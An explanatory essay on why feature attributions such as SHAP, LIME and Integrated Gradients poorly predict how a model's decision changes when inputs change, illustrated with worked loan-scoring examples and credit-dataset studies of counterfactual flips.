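# Why local feature attributions are poor guides to what a model does when its input changes

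## What a feature attribution reports and what a what-if question asks

A local feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, for a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A bank that refuses a loan because of such a prediction may give the applicant an attribution that includes "income: −5". The applicant will probably want to know whether earning more would help. The score measures how income contributed to the prediction already made, relative to some reference, but the applicant is asking what the model would predict if the income were different. There is a sound way to answer that question from the score for simple models, but generally not for the complicated models that people most want explained.

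### Where the scores come from

Scores of this kind are nearly always relative to a baseline, the reference input, or set of inputs, against which an attribution measures each feature's contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: an input of all zeros, the population mean, examples from the training data, or something suited to the medium, such as a blurred copy of an image. For a loan, the bank's other applicants are a natural baseline. Many methods also have the property of completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define it by an equation. With $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $\mu$ for the baseline and $\phi_j$ for the score of feature $j$, it reads

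$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

If the average applicant gets 60 points and this one gets 52, the attribution scores must sum to −8, perhaps −5 for income and −3 across everything else. This rule sets the total from the model's output at $x$ and on the baseline, and doesn't constrain the output anywhere else.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, so that $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction and $v(F)$, with the full set $F$ known, is the prediction itself. Now reveal the applicant's features one at a time and note how far each one moves the expected output. In a non-linear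 model, or with correlated features, the size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. To compute $v$, one can average the unknown features either over people who match the applicant on the known ones or over everybody. In general, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

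LIME fits a small model to the big one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many altered copies of the input, run the model on each, weight each copy by its closeness to the original, and fit a linear model with only a few features to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In their text and image examples, the copies have words missing or patches greyed out, so a coefficient describes the effect of removing a piece. This is closer to the applicant's question, since LIME gives most weight to the model's behaviour near the input. But the scores depend heavily on what counts as near, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. Lundberg and Lee also point out that LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction.

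Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is for models with slopes one can compute, neural networks above all. It follows the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the input $x$ and accumulates the model's slope in each feature along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

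Integrated Gradients scores are complete, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Sundararajan and colleagues show why the slope at the input isn't enough, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope at the input is 0, even though moving from 0 to 2 changes the output. Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1, which is a sensible measure of its contribution but doesn't help someone predict the effect of moving $x$ from 2 to 3, which is zero.

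Two complete methods can also divide the same total differently. For example, if the model computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

### Contribution, flips and the world outside the model

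A what-if question asks what the model would output if specific features of an input had different values. Often the person asking cares only about a flip, which is a change in the predicted class or decision after the input changes. A counterfactual explanation is a set of feature changes that flips the decision, where no smaller subset of those changes would flip it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000.

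The "no smaller part" condition appears in Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. Let $C$ be the decision procedure, $I$ the applicant's data, and $I'(E)$ the same data with the features in $E$ set to chosen alternative values, such as the population mean. Then $E$ is a counterfactual explanation if

$$C(I'(E)) \neq C(I) \quad\text{and}\quad C(I'(E')) = C(I)\ \text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E.$$

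One refusal can have several such explanations. In one credit example, setting either the loan amount or income to its average flips the decision, as does changing two credit-score fields together.

"Why was I refused, and what can I do?" therefore runs together three questions that need different information.

A feature attribution is built to answer the question "What contributed to this score?" Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, treat a set of SHAP values as an answer to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", that is, why the model made this prediction and not the average one. They add that the average may be a poor comparison, since there may be no possible input that produces it.

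*What change would flip the decision?* Here one has to know the model's output on changed inputs, and where the bank draws its line.

Predicting what would happen in the world if a feature changed requires facts that are not in the model, because a person who changes one feature usually changes others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example. A lender's formula adds salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If the balance stays fixed, the salary has to rise to $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a rise to $85,000 adds $3,000 to the balance, which the formula counts as $15,000. The applicant then reaches $225,000 with a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000.

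The error can also go the other way. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual explanation recommends higher elevation, but higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not change at all. Other inputs can also change over time. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant whose bank advises her to add $10,000 to her account. She can save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies, and age is one of the model's inputs.

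### Why the what-if reading is tempting

For a linear model it works. Take $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ with independent features, and let $m_j$ be the mean of feature $j$. When only the features in $S$ are known, the expected output puts the mean in place of every unknown value:

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j\in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j\notin S} w_j m_j.$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $w_i m_i$ with $w_i x_i$ and leaves every other term unchanged. This changes the sum by $w_i(x_i - m_i)$ no matter which features were revealed earlier, so averaging over orderings gives $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - m_i)$.

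The applicant's income is 40, the mean is 50 and income's attribution score is −5. A reader who knows the model is linear can solve $-5 = w\,(40-50)$ to get $w = 0.5$, and correctly predict that 4 more units of income will raise the model's output by 2 points, from 52 to 54.

This required not only the score but also the applicant's income, the mean, and the knowledge that the model is linear. One mistake Sarpong and Commey list is to read the score as the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one unit. On that reading, an extra unit of income would lower this applicant's prediction by 5 points. The sign alone can also mislead. If the applicant's debt is 30 against a mean of 20 and also scores −5, its weight is −0.5. The applicant should then lower debt but raise income, even though the two features have the same score and the model is linear.

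In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Four of them took the sign and size of a SHAP score as guidance on which way to move the feature. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest how it happens. Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed, but when they wanted something it did not contain, they often filled in their own assumptions about how it worked.

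### What breaks the inference

Extrapolating linearly from an attribution can fail even with a single feature if the model is curved. Kumar and colleagues use $f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person at $x=1$ gets an output of 2 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP score is 2. Since this person is one unit above the mean, linear extrapolation predicts that another unit will add 2 more. But the curve peaks at $x=1$, and moving to $x=2$ lowers the output to 1.

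When a model is curved, changing the baseline can flip the sign of a feature's score even though the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which assumes independent features, illustrates this with $g = x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person at $x_2 = 4$, where the slope in $x_2$ is −8. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its Shapley value is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value is +12. Someone going by the sign would give opposite advice in the two cases. Someone who also knew the means, 3.5 and 5, would infer slopes of −6 and −12, which have the right sign but the wrong size.

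Interactions between features are a separate problem because they make the effect of changing one feature depend on the values of the others. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every feature receives an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For two features at 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each scores 5. Raising the first feature by one unit increases the output to 20, while raising the second by one unit increases it to 11. The linear recipe predicts gains of 5 and 0.5, half the true gains of 10 and 1, and a reader could not detect the error from the scores. Günther and colleagues therefore accept what-if readings of SHAP plots only where the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes a separate term.

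Even a reader who understands the model exactly can mispredict a decision without knowing the decision threshold. The applicant's 4 extra units of income raise the prediction from 52 to 54. That changes the decision if the bank lends at 53, but if it lends at 60, the applicant needs 16 extra units instead of 4. The attribution is the same in both cases. The threshold may also depend on more than the model's output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a lender may accept a fairly high probability of default when the interest rate is high enough.

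These are small examples, but the difficulty is general, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove a formal limit that covers both SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

### Testing the reading, and putting it into prose

Researchers can measure whether an attribution helps people predict a model's outputs. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict those outputs, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests of it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In one, forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output on a given input. Their version also showed the observer the explanation of that input, which can make the task trivial because a LIME explanation may include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explain one set of examples and test people on another.

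Counterfactual simulation is closer to the applicant's situation. The observer sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked people what must change to reach a desired output; Hase and Bansal turned this into a prediction task because it is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures what the explanation adds as the gain in accuracy between two rounds of prediction. The predictor answers first from the original input, its output and the changed input, and then again with the explanation added.

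Increasingly, the applicant would get sentences instead of a table, written by a narrator, which is a language model that turns an attribution into prose and may answer questions about it. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the narrator receives the SHAP values and the average prediction, and is instructed to tell a lay reader why the model produced its forecast and how far to trust it. If the applicant asks whether earning more would help, a narrator with only that material can still answer with a confident yes and a plausible reason. Narrators do add reasons of their own. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), one brought autumn weather into its explanation of an energy forecast. Readers prefer such prose to raw tables, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) concludes from this that a wrong narrative is worse than a wrong table.

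The automatic checker in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative, compares them with the SHAP table, and rates the narrative "100% faithful" if they all match. A narrative could pass this check and still include the false claim that a raise would get the applicant the loan, because the table doesn't show the model's output at a higher income.

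## Three scoring rules and a refused loan: attributions compared with what changes the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues test importance scores on three scoring rules small enough to check by hand. Each rule computes a score $Y$ from three features, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, which are either 0 or 1. The decision is 1 whenever $Y$ is at least 1. The input is always $(1,1,1)$, and removing a feature means resetting it to 0. The features could be warning signs on a loan file, with decision 1 meaning refusal. The applicant has all three warning signs and wants to know which to clear.

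### A feature that moves the score but not the decision

Suppose the lender's score is

$$Y_1 = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3,$$

which comes to 22 for this applicant. Starting from $(0,0,0)$, the three features can join in six orders, and each feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds.

| Joining order | $A_3$ adds | $A_1$ adds | $A_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_3, A_1, A_2$ | 0 | 11 | 11 |
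| $A_3, A_2, A_1$ | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_2$ | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| $A_2, A_3, A_1$ | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_2, A_1, A_3$ | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **6** | **6** |

$A_3$ has the highest value, so an applicant who uses the list to decide what to change will start there. Clearing it lowers the score from 22 to 2, and the loan is still refused. $A_3$ never affects the decision, because the score is at least 1 without $A_3$ if $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and 0 with $A_3$ if neither is. The applicant gets the loan only by clearing both $A_1$ and $A_2$.

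### Shapley values for the decision itself

An obvious fix is to run the same calculation on the decision, counted as 0 or 1, instead of on the score. Under $Y_1$, whichever of $A_1$ and $A_2$ joins first takes the decision from 0 to 1, and later additions change nothing. Each joins before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 and $A_3$ gets 0, which fixes the problem with $A_3$.

The second score is $Y_2 = A_1A_2$. The decision becomes 1 only when the later of $A_1$ and $A_2$ is added. Each is later in half of the orders, so the values are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But this applicant can get the loan by clearing either warning sign, whereas under $Y_1$ clearing only one leaves the decision unchanged.

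Fernández-Loría and colleagues then construct a score for which a value of 0 is itself misleading:

$$Y_3 = A_1A_2A_3 + (1 - A_3)(A_1 + A_2 - 2A_1A_2).$$

This equals 1 when all three features are present, when only $A_1$ is, or when only $A_2$ is, and 0 otherwise. Clearing any single warning sign, including $A_3$, therefore gets the applicant the loan. Yet the average for $A_3$ is 0, because adding it raises the decision from 0 to 1 in the two orders where it is added last, lowers it from 1 to 0 in the two where it is added second, and changes nothing in the two where it is added first.

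| Score | Shapley values for the decision | What the applicant can clear to get the loan |
|---|---|---|
| $Y_1$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ and $A_2$ together |
| $Y_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ alone, or $A_2$ alone |
| $Y_3$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ alone, or $A_2$ alone, or $A_3$ alone |

$Y_3$ is contrived, because clearing $A_3$ gets the loan but then clearing $A_2$ as well loses it, which no sensible lender would want. $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are much more ordinary, since their decisions amount to "refuse if either sign is present" and "refuse if both are".

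### What the average discards

A what-if question about one feature compares the applicant's full file with the same file minus that feature. The difference is the feature's contribution when it joins last. These last-place contributions to the decision are 0, 0, 0 under $Y_1$, 1, 1, 0 under $Y_2$, and 1, 1, 1 under $Y_3$, so they differ between the rules. The Shapley value averages them with contributions from the other joining orders, which describe what the feature would do for somebody who lacked some of the applicant's other features. Kumar and colleagues make the general point that the effect of changing one input is only one term in the average. Its weight is one third with three features and one twelfth with twelve.

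Last-place contributions wouldn't be enough either. Under $Y_1$ they are all 0, yet the applicant can still get the loan by clearing two signs at once. Answering every question of this kind requires the decision for every combination of kept and reset features. There are eight combinations for three features and 4,096 for twelve, but an attribution gives only one number per feature.

### Four refused loans

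For a realistic case, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used data from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest and trained a logistic regression on 70% of them to predict default from twelve features. They then simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted probability of default above 23%. The refusals are hypothetical, since Lending Club had issued all of these loans. They computed SHAP values for the decision, not the probability, which is the fix described above.

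For the four refused loans that they examine, loan amount has the highest SHAP value every time. Loan 1 is a request for $28,000. It has six counterfactual explanations, each of which turns the refusal into an approval by resetting the listed features to their averages:

| Features reset to the average | Where the applicant stands now |
|---|---|
| Loan amount | $16,122 above |
| Income and lower end of credit-score range | $9,065 below; 16 points below |
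| Income and upper end of credit-score range | $9,065 below; 16 points below |
| Income and length of credit history | $9,065 below; 92 months below |
| Income and monthly instalment | $9,065 below; $540 above |
| Income, revolving balance and share of credit line in use | $9,065 below; $4,825 below; 12 points above |

For Loan 1, changing the top-ranked feature would have worked, because an average loan amount is enough by itself to reverse the refusal. The ranking is less useful for income, which appears in five of the six counterfactual explanations but never alone. An applicant who raised only income to the average would still be refused. Loan 4 has the same most important features according to SHAP, but for that applicant an average income is enough. Loan 4 has fifteen counterfactual explanations, and the only one it shares with Loan 1 is the loan amount.

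Fernández-Loría and colleagues then recreate the contrast between $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ with Loan 4. They let only loan amount and income vary, and SHAP gives each feature 0.5. At the 23% cut-off, resetting either one is enough to get the loan. If the lender lowers the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, getting the loan requires resetting both, but the SHAP values are still 0.5 each.

The counterfactual explanations also have a weakness, because they depend on the values to which the features are reset. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the plain averages with values typical of similar approved applicants, Loan 1 had only one explanation, an income $32,568 lower than expected. Loan amount no longer appeared because similar people ask for about as much. Some of the resets also describe loans that could not exist. All the loans have the same interest rate and term, so the amount borrowed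 determines the monthly instalment, but the explanation that resets the loan amount leaves the instalment $540 above average. Kumar and colleagues object to many versions of SHAP on similar grounds. If one feature is the product of two others, varying them separately gives the model combinations absent from its training data, and its outputs for those combinations can still affect the scores.

The table for Loan 1 correctly shows what this model does under one particular set of resets, but it isn't advice on what to do at the bank. An applicant can use it to look up whether an average income would have been enough, which the SHAP ranking doesn't show.

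### When the feature that matters scores zero

A feature like $A_3$ under $Y_3$, with a value of 0 and the power to change the outcome, is easy to produce in simpler models. Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who works on logic-based explanation, and his colleagues have published a series of them. The smallest appears in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model has two features, each 0 or 1:

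| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1 is 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Feature 1 is 1** | 1 | 1 |

The input is $(1,1)$, with output 1. Changing feature 2 alone does nothing, while changing feature 1 moves the output to 1.5. For the SHAP values, treat the four inputs as equally likely. The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 once feature 1 is known, and 1.25 if only feature 2 is known. Averaging over the two orders gives

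$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

The scores are complete, since they add up to $1 - 0.75$, but all of the credit goes to the feature that cannot change the output by itself. Feature 1's contributions cancel because learning its value raises the expected output when it comes first and lowers it by the same amount when it comes second. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to continuous models that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes.

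*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a general definition of when a feature is relevant to a prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. Equivalently, a relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they are free to take any value. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that irrelevant features should score 0 and relevant ones should not, and they show that exact Shapley values violate both requirements. One of their classifiers outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. At $(1,0,1)$ the irrelevant $x_3$ has a Shapley value of 1/8, and at $(1,1,1)$ the relevant $x_1$ has a value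 of 0. This classifier outputs a class directly, so an underlying score cannot be the cause of these violations.

Calling $x_3$ "irrelevant" is too strong, though. At $(1,0,1)$, changing $x_1$ flips the output from 0 to 1 only because $x_3$ is 1, so anyone asking what would happen if $x_1$ were different needs to know $x_3$. The model does depend on $x_3$, and the value of 1/8 reflects that. It misleads only someone who takes it as a reason to change $x_3$.

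A feature the model ignores can also get credit if it is correlated with one the model uses, as Kumar and colleagues explain. Suppose the output is just $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. If the calculation fills in unknown features from people who match the applicant on the known ones, then learning either feature reveals the output, so the two get equal scores even though changing $x_2$ alone would not change the output.

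*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) predicts that using Shapley values in high-risk domains will inevitably lead people to overlook important features, but the examples here prove only that this can happen. Their features are independent and every value is equally likely, so counts of how often top-ranked features flip predictions on benchmark data are better evidence about ordinary use.

Exact Shapley values usually require too much computation, so software such as SHAP estimates them. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's estimates with exact values for 3,200 predictions from models small enough to compute both. SHAP ranked the features correctly for 113 of them, or 3.5%.

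Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, trace the trouble to the quantity that SHAP averages and not to Shapley's formula. They keep the formula but replace the expected output with a yes-or-no test:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the two-feature model above, this correctly gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0. It also corrects the scores for $Y_3$, where only the full set of features guarantees a refusal, so each feature scores 1/3. But it doesn't separate $Y_1$ from $Y_2$. Under $Y_1$, fixing either $A_1$ or $A_2$ guarantees the refusal, and under $Y_2$ both must be fixed, so the calculation is the same as before and gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in both cases. The new test prevents false zeros, but the averaging still hides whether the applicant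 must change one feature or two.

### "SHAP explains scores, not decisions"

A defender of SHAP can reply that its designers built it to explain a model's score, so it shouldn't be blamed for failing to explain what a lender does with that score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues agree, writing that their argument is "not an indictment" of importance scores, which had a different purpose.

The reply works for $Y_1$. $A_3$ contributes a lot to the score of 22, and it has no effect on the decision only because of where the lender put the cut-off. Even so, removing $A_3$ lowers the score by 20, not by its attributed value of 10. The reply does not work for $Y_2$ and $Y_3$. Those scores are always 0 or 1, so the score and the decision are the same number, and the Shapley values for the score are the same 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Under $Y_3$, clearing $A_3$ takes the score itself from 1 to 0, yet $A_3$ still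 gets a value of 0. The two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues also models a score, with no cut-off.

In the Lending Club study, by contrast, the reply goes further than one might expect. A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds of default, $g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. With the average applicant as the baseline, each feature's SHAP value for the log-odds is therefore, as in any linear model, its weight times its distance from the average. Resetting a set of features $E$ to their averages subtracts exactly their SHAP values. If $t$ is the log-odds at the cut-off, the refusal becomes an approval when

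$$\sum_{i\in E}\phi_i \;\ge\; g(x) - t.$$

An applicant with the twelve log-odds values and the gap $g(x) - t$ could work out the whole table for Loan 1 by addition. The applicant could also understand the effect of a stricter lender. Lowering the cut-off from 23% to 20.5% leaves every $\phi_i$ unchanged but widens the gap by about 0.15, so one change is no longer enough for Loan 4.

A yes-or-no cut-off turns an additive model into one with interactions, so a feature's SHAP value for the decision depends on the other features too, unlike its value for the log-odds. The same is true of its value for the probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares SHAP values for these outputs in such models, where the same feature can be positive for one output and negative for another. The loan study is therefore weaker evidence against attributions of scores than against attributions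 of decisions. An applicant given attributions of an additive score mostly lacks the distance to the cut-off, which the lender could provide.

That remedy depends on additivity, and many models in use are not additive. In another study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used boosted trees, which can combine features in complicated ways, to choose which households a veterans' charity should write to for donations. One model predicted the probability of a gift and another its size, and the system multiplied the two predictions and selected the top 5% of households. For one selected household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of gift size, which suggests that it counted against sending the letter. Yet this feature appears in all six counterfactual explanations listed for the decision to send it. Part of the mismatch may come from the multiplication, since the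 SHAP value describes only one of the two models. But the household's average gift was above the mean, and in each explanation, changing that figure and others to the mean would have taken the household off the list, while changing only the others would not.

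## Income and credit data: do the top-ranked features flip the prediction?

Hand-built scoring rules show that changing a top-ranked feature can leave a decision unchanged, but not how often this happens with ordinary data. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. They trained models on three standard datasets, used LIME and SHAP to rank the features behind 200 test predictions from each, and checked whether changing the top-ranked features would flip those predictions.

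| Dataset | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 8 | Whether a person in 1994 census data earns more than $50,000 |
| LendingClub | 8 | Whether a borrower repays a loan made between 2007 and 2011 |
| German-Credit | 20 | Whether a bank customer is a good or bad credit risk |

### Counting flips with a search

The counts come from a counterfactual generator, a program that searches for altered inputs to which the model gives a different class. Mothilal and colleagues used two. For an input $x$ and a target class $y$, the method of Wachter and colleagues looks for the altered input $c$ that minimises

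$$\text{yloss}(f(c), y) + \lambda_1\,\text{dist}(c, x).$$

The first term is large when the model's output for $c$ is far from the target class, and the second is large when $c$ is far from the original input. Repeating the search from new random starting points can give several counterfactuals, but may produce duplicates. The other generator, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), searches for a set of counterfactuals at once and adds a reward for differences between them.

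To measure the necessity of a feature $x_j$ with original value $a$, they let the generator change that feature and nothing else. They request $n_{CF}$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ inputs and compute the success rate:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\sum_{i,\;x_j \neq a} \mathbb{1}(CF_i)}{n_{CF}\cdot N}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(CF_i)$ is 1 if the generator returns a counterfactual that flips the prediction and differs from the others for that input. Requesting four counterfactuals for each of 200 inputs makes 800 requests, so 240 successes would give a necessity of 30%.

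For sufficiency they freeze $x_j$ at $a$ and let everything else change. If the feature were enough to secure the prediction, every search would fail. But searches sometimes fail even when every feature is free, so the measure is the drop in the success rate that freezing the feature causes:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(CF_i)}{n_{CF}\cdot N} - \frac{\sum_{i,\;x_j \leftarrow a} \mathbb{1}(CF_i)}{n_{CF}\cdot N}.$$

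If the generator succeeds 100% of the time with all features free and 85% with income frozen, income has a sufficiency of 15%.

### Low necessity, and sufficiency near zero

In German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. The other seventeen features had a necessity of almost 100% when they could all change together. The pattern in Adult-Income was similar but weaker. In both datasets, the sufficiency of each top-three feature was close to zero, because the generators found about as many flips with the feature frozen as when it could change.

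LendingClub was different because one of its features is the loan grade. The lender assigns each loan one of seven grades, based on the borrower's credit score and other factors, to indicate how likely repayment is. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the test inputs and SHAP for 73%. When Mothilal and colleagues requested one counterfactual per input, changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to flip the prediction. This is the best case for using an attribution to predict flips, though it wouldn't help applicants much, since they can't change the lender's grade. With DiCE, even the grade had a sufficiency below 20%.

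Necessity did generally fall with rank. The one exception in these three datasets was LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, which was usually education.

Mothilal and colleagues also let the top three features change together. Necessity rose, but it stayed below 100% when they requested more than one counterfactual per input, especially in German-Credit. An applicant needs only one way to flip the decision, so this shortfall doesn't show that changing all three would fail.

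### What a successful search proves

Mothilal and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency in ways that are closer to everyday usage than their measurements are. Necessity is the share of a feature's alternative values that flip the prediction, and sufficiency is the share of situations in which the prediction stays the same while the feature is fixed. A generator doesn't estimate these shares, because it searches for flips instead of sampling values at random, and it succeeds if it finds even one rare combination that flips the prediction.

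In the paper's small example, a model outputs 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$, both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the input is $(1,1)$. The output flips if $x_1$ alone drops below about 0.89 or if $x_2$ alone drops below 0.5.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative values that flip the output | 89% | 50% |
| Can a search find a flip by changing only this feature? | Yes | Yes |
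| Values of the other feature that preserve the output when this one is fixed | 50% | 11% |
| Can a search find a flip with this feature frozen? | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP score, training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP score, median input as baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 |

$x_1$ is both more necessary and more sufficient than $x_2$ under the definitions, and SHAP with the training data as baseline ranks them correctly. However, the search gives both features a necessity of 100% and a sufficiency of 0 when only one counterfactual is requested.

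The near-zero sufficiency in Adult-Income and German-Credit is therefore weak evidence against the rankings. It means that some change to the other features could flip the prediction, which is unsurprising when Adult-Income has seven other features and German-Credit has nineteen. Keeping the top feature fixed could still preserve the prediction in most realistic cases.

The necessity results are more useful to someone with a what-if question. An applicant who asks "could any change to my income get me the loan?" is asking about the kind of flip the generator searches for. If a search over one feature finds nothing, either no value of that feature works or the search missed one that does. So the true share of applicants with a flip available can be higher than the measured necessity, but not lower. Trying every value of a single feature would avoid this problem.

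The last row of the table shows a weakness in the SHAP half of the experiment. SHAP was slow with a large baseline, so Mothilal and colleagues used a single artificial input as the baseline, with every feature set to its median. In the small example, this baseline gives $x_2$ a score of exactly 0, although lowering $x_2$ to 0.49 flips the output. They acknowledge that this choice may have limited SHAP. A fuller baseline might have produced rankings that did better.

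### How many counterfactuals, and from which generator

The number of counterfactuals requested also affects the results. The loan grade has seven levels, so any loan has only six alternative grades. If only the grade can change and eight distinct counterfactuals are requested, the success rate can't exceed six out of eight, or 75%, however much the model relies on the grade. For a yes-or-no feature, the limit is one out of eight. Changing several features together allows far more combinations, which avoids this limit. When DiCE had to generate more than four counterfactuals, changing the features outside LendingClub's top three succeeded more often than changing the grade, at least partly because the grade has so few alternatives.

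This does not explain the German-Credit result, where the top features stayed at or below 50% even when Mothilal and colleagues requested only one counterfactual per input.

The two generators can also disagree. On LendingClub, the most important feature looked more sufficient with Wachter's method than with DiCE, because Wachter's method often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals once that feature was frozen. *GradCFA* (2026), which introduces a rival generator, measured how varied each method's counterfactuals were on a different credit-approval dataset. DiCE scored 0.84 and Wachter's method 0.35, where higher means more varied. A low success rate when eight counterfactuals are requested may therefore reflect the generator rather than the feature.

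### One feature against seventeen

The most striking gap, between the top feature (below 50%) and the remaining features (near 100%), comes from the least fair comparison. In German-Credit, it compares one feature with seventeen that can all change at once. Even with a perfect ranking, almost any seventeen features would score higher than almost any single one. *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria* (Pawar, Beder and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism and argues that a test should cover every feature and account for their order.

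It would be better to compare the top-ranked feature with a single lower-ranked one. Mothilal and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. In German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant supports, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. So low-ranked features can be among the changes that flip a prediction. But DiCE's objective rewards variety among counterfactuals and discourages needless changes without ruling them out, so a feature can be changed in many counterfactuals without being needed for any of them.

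In Mothilal and colleagues' results, a higher-ranked feature is generally more likely than a lower-ranked one to flip the prediction by itself. Even the top feature often can't, though, and in German-Credit it usually can't. They conclude that the top features are "neither sufficient nor necessary", which is a stronger claim than their numbers support.

### A hospital model with 222 features

Mothilal and colleagues repeated the test on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Its inputs are 13 measures of severity recorded on arrival, 9 demographic features and 200 yes-or-no features for possible complaints. They again explained 200 test predictions, this time using only DiCE.

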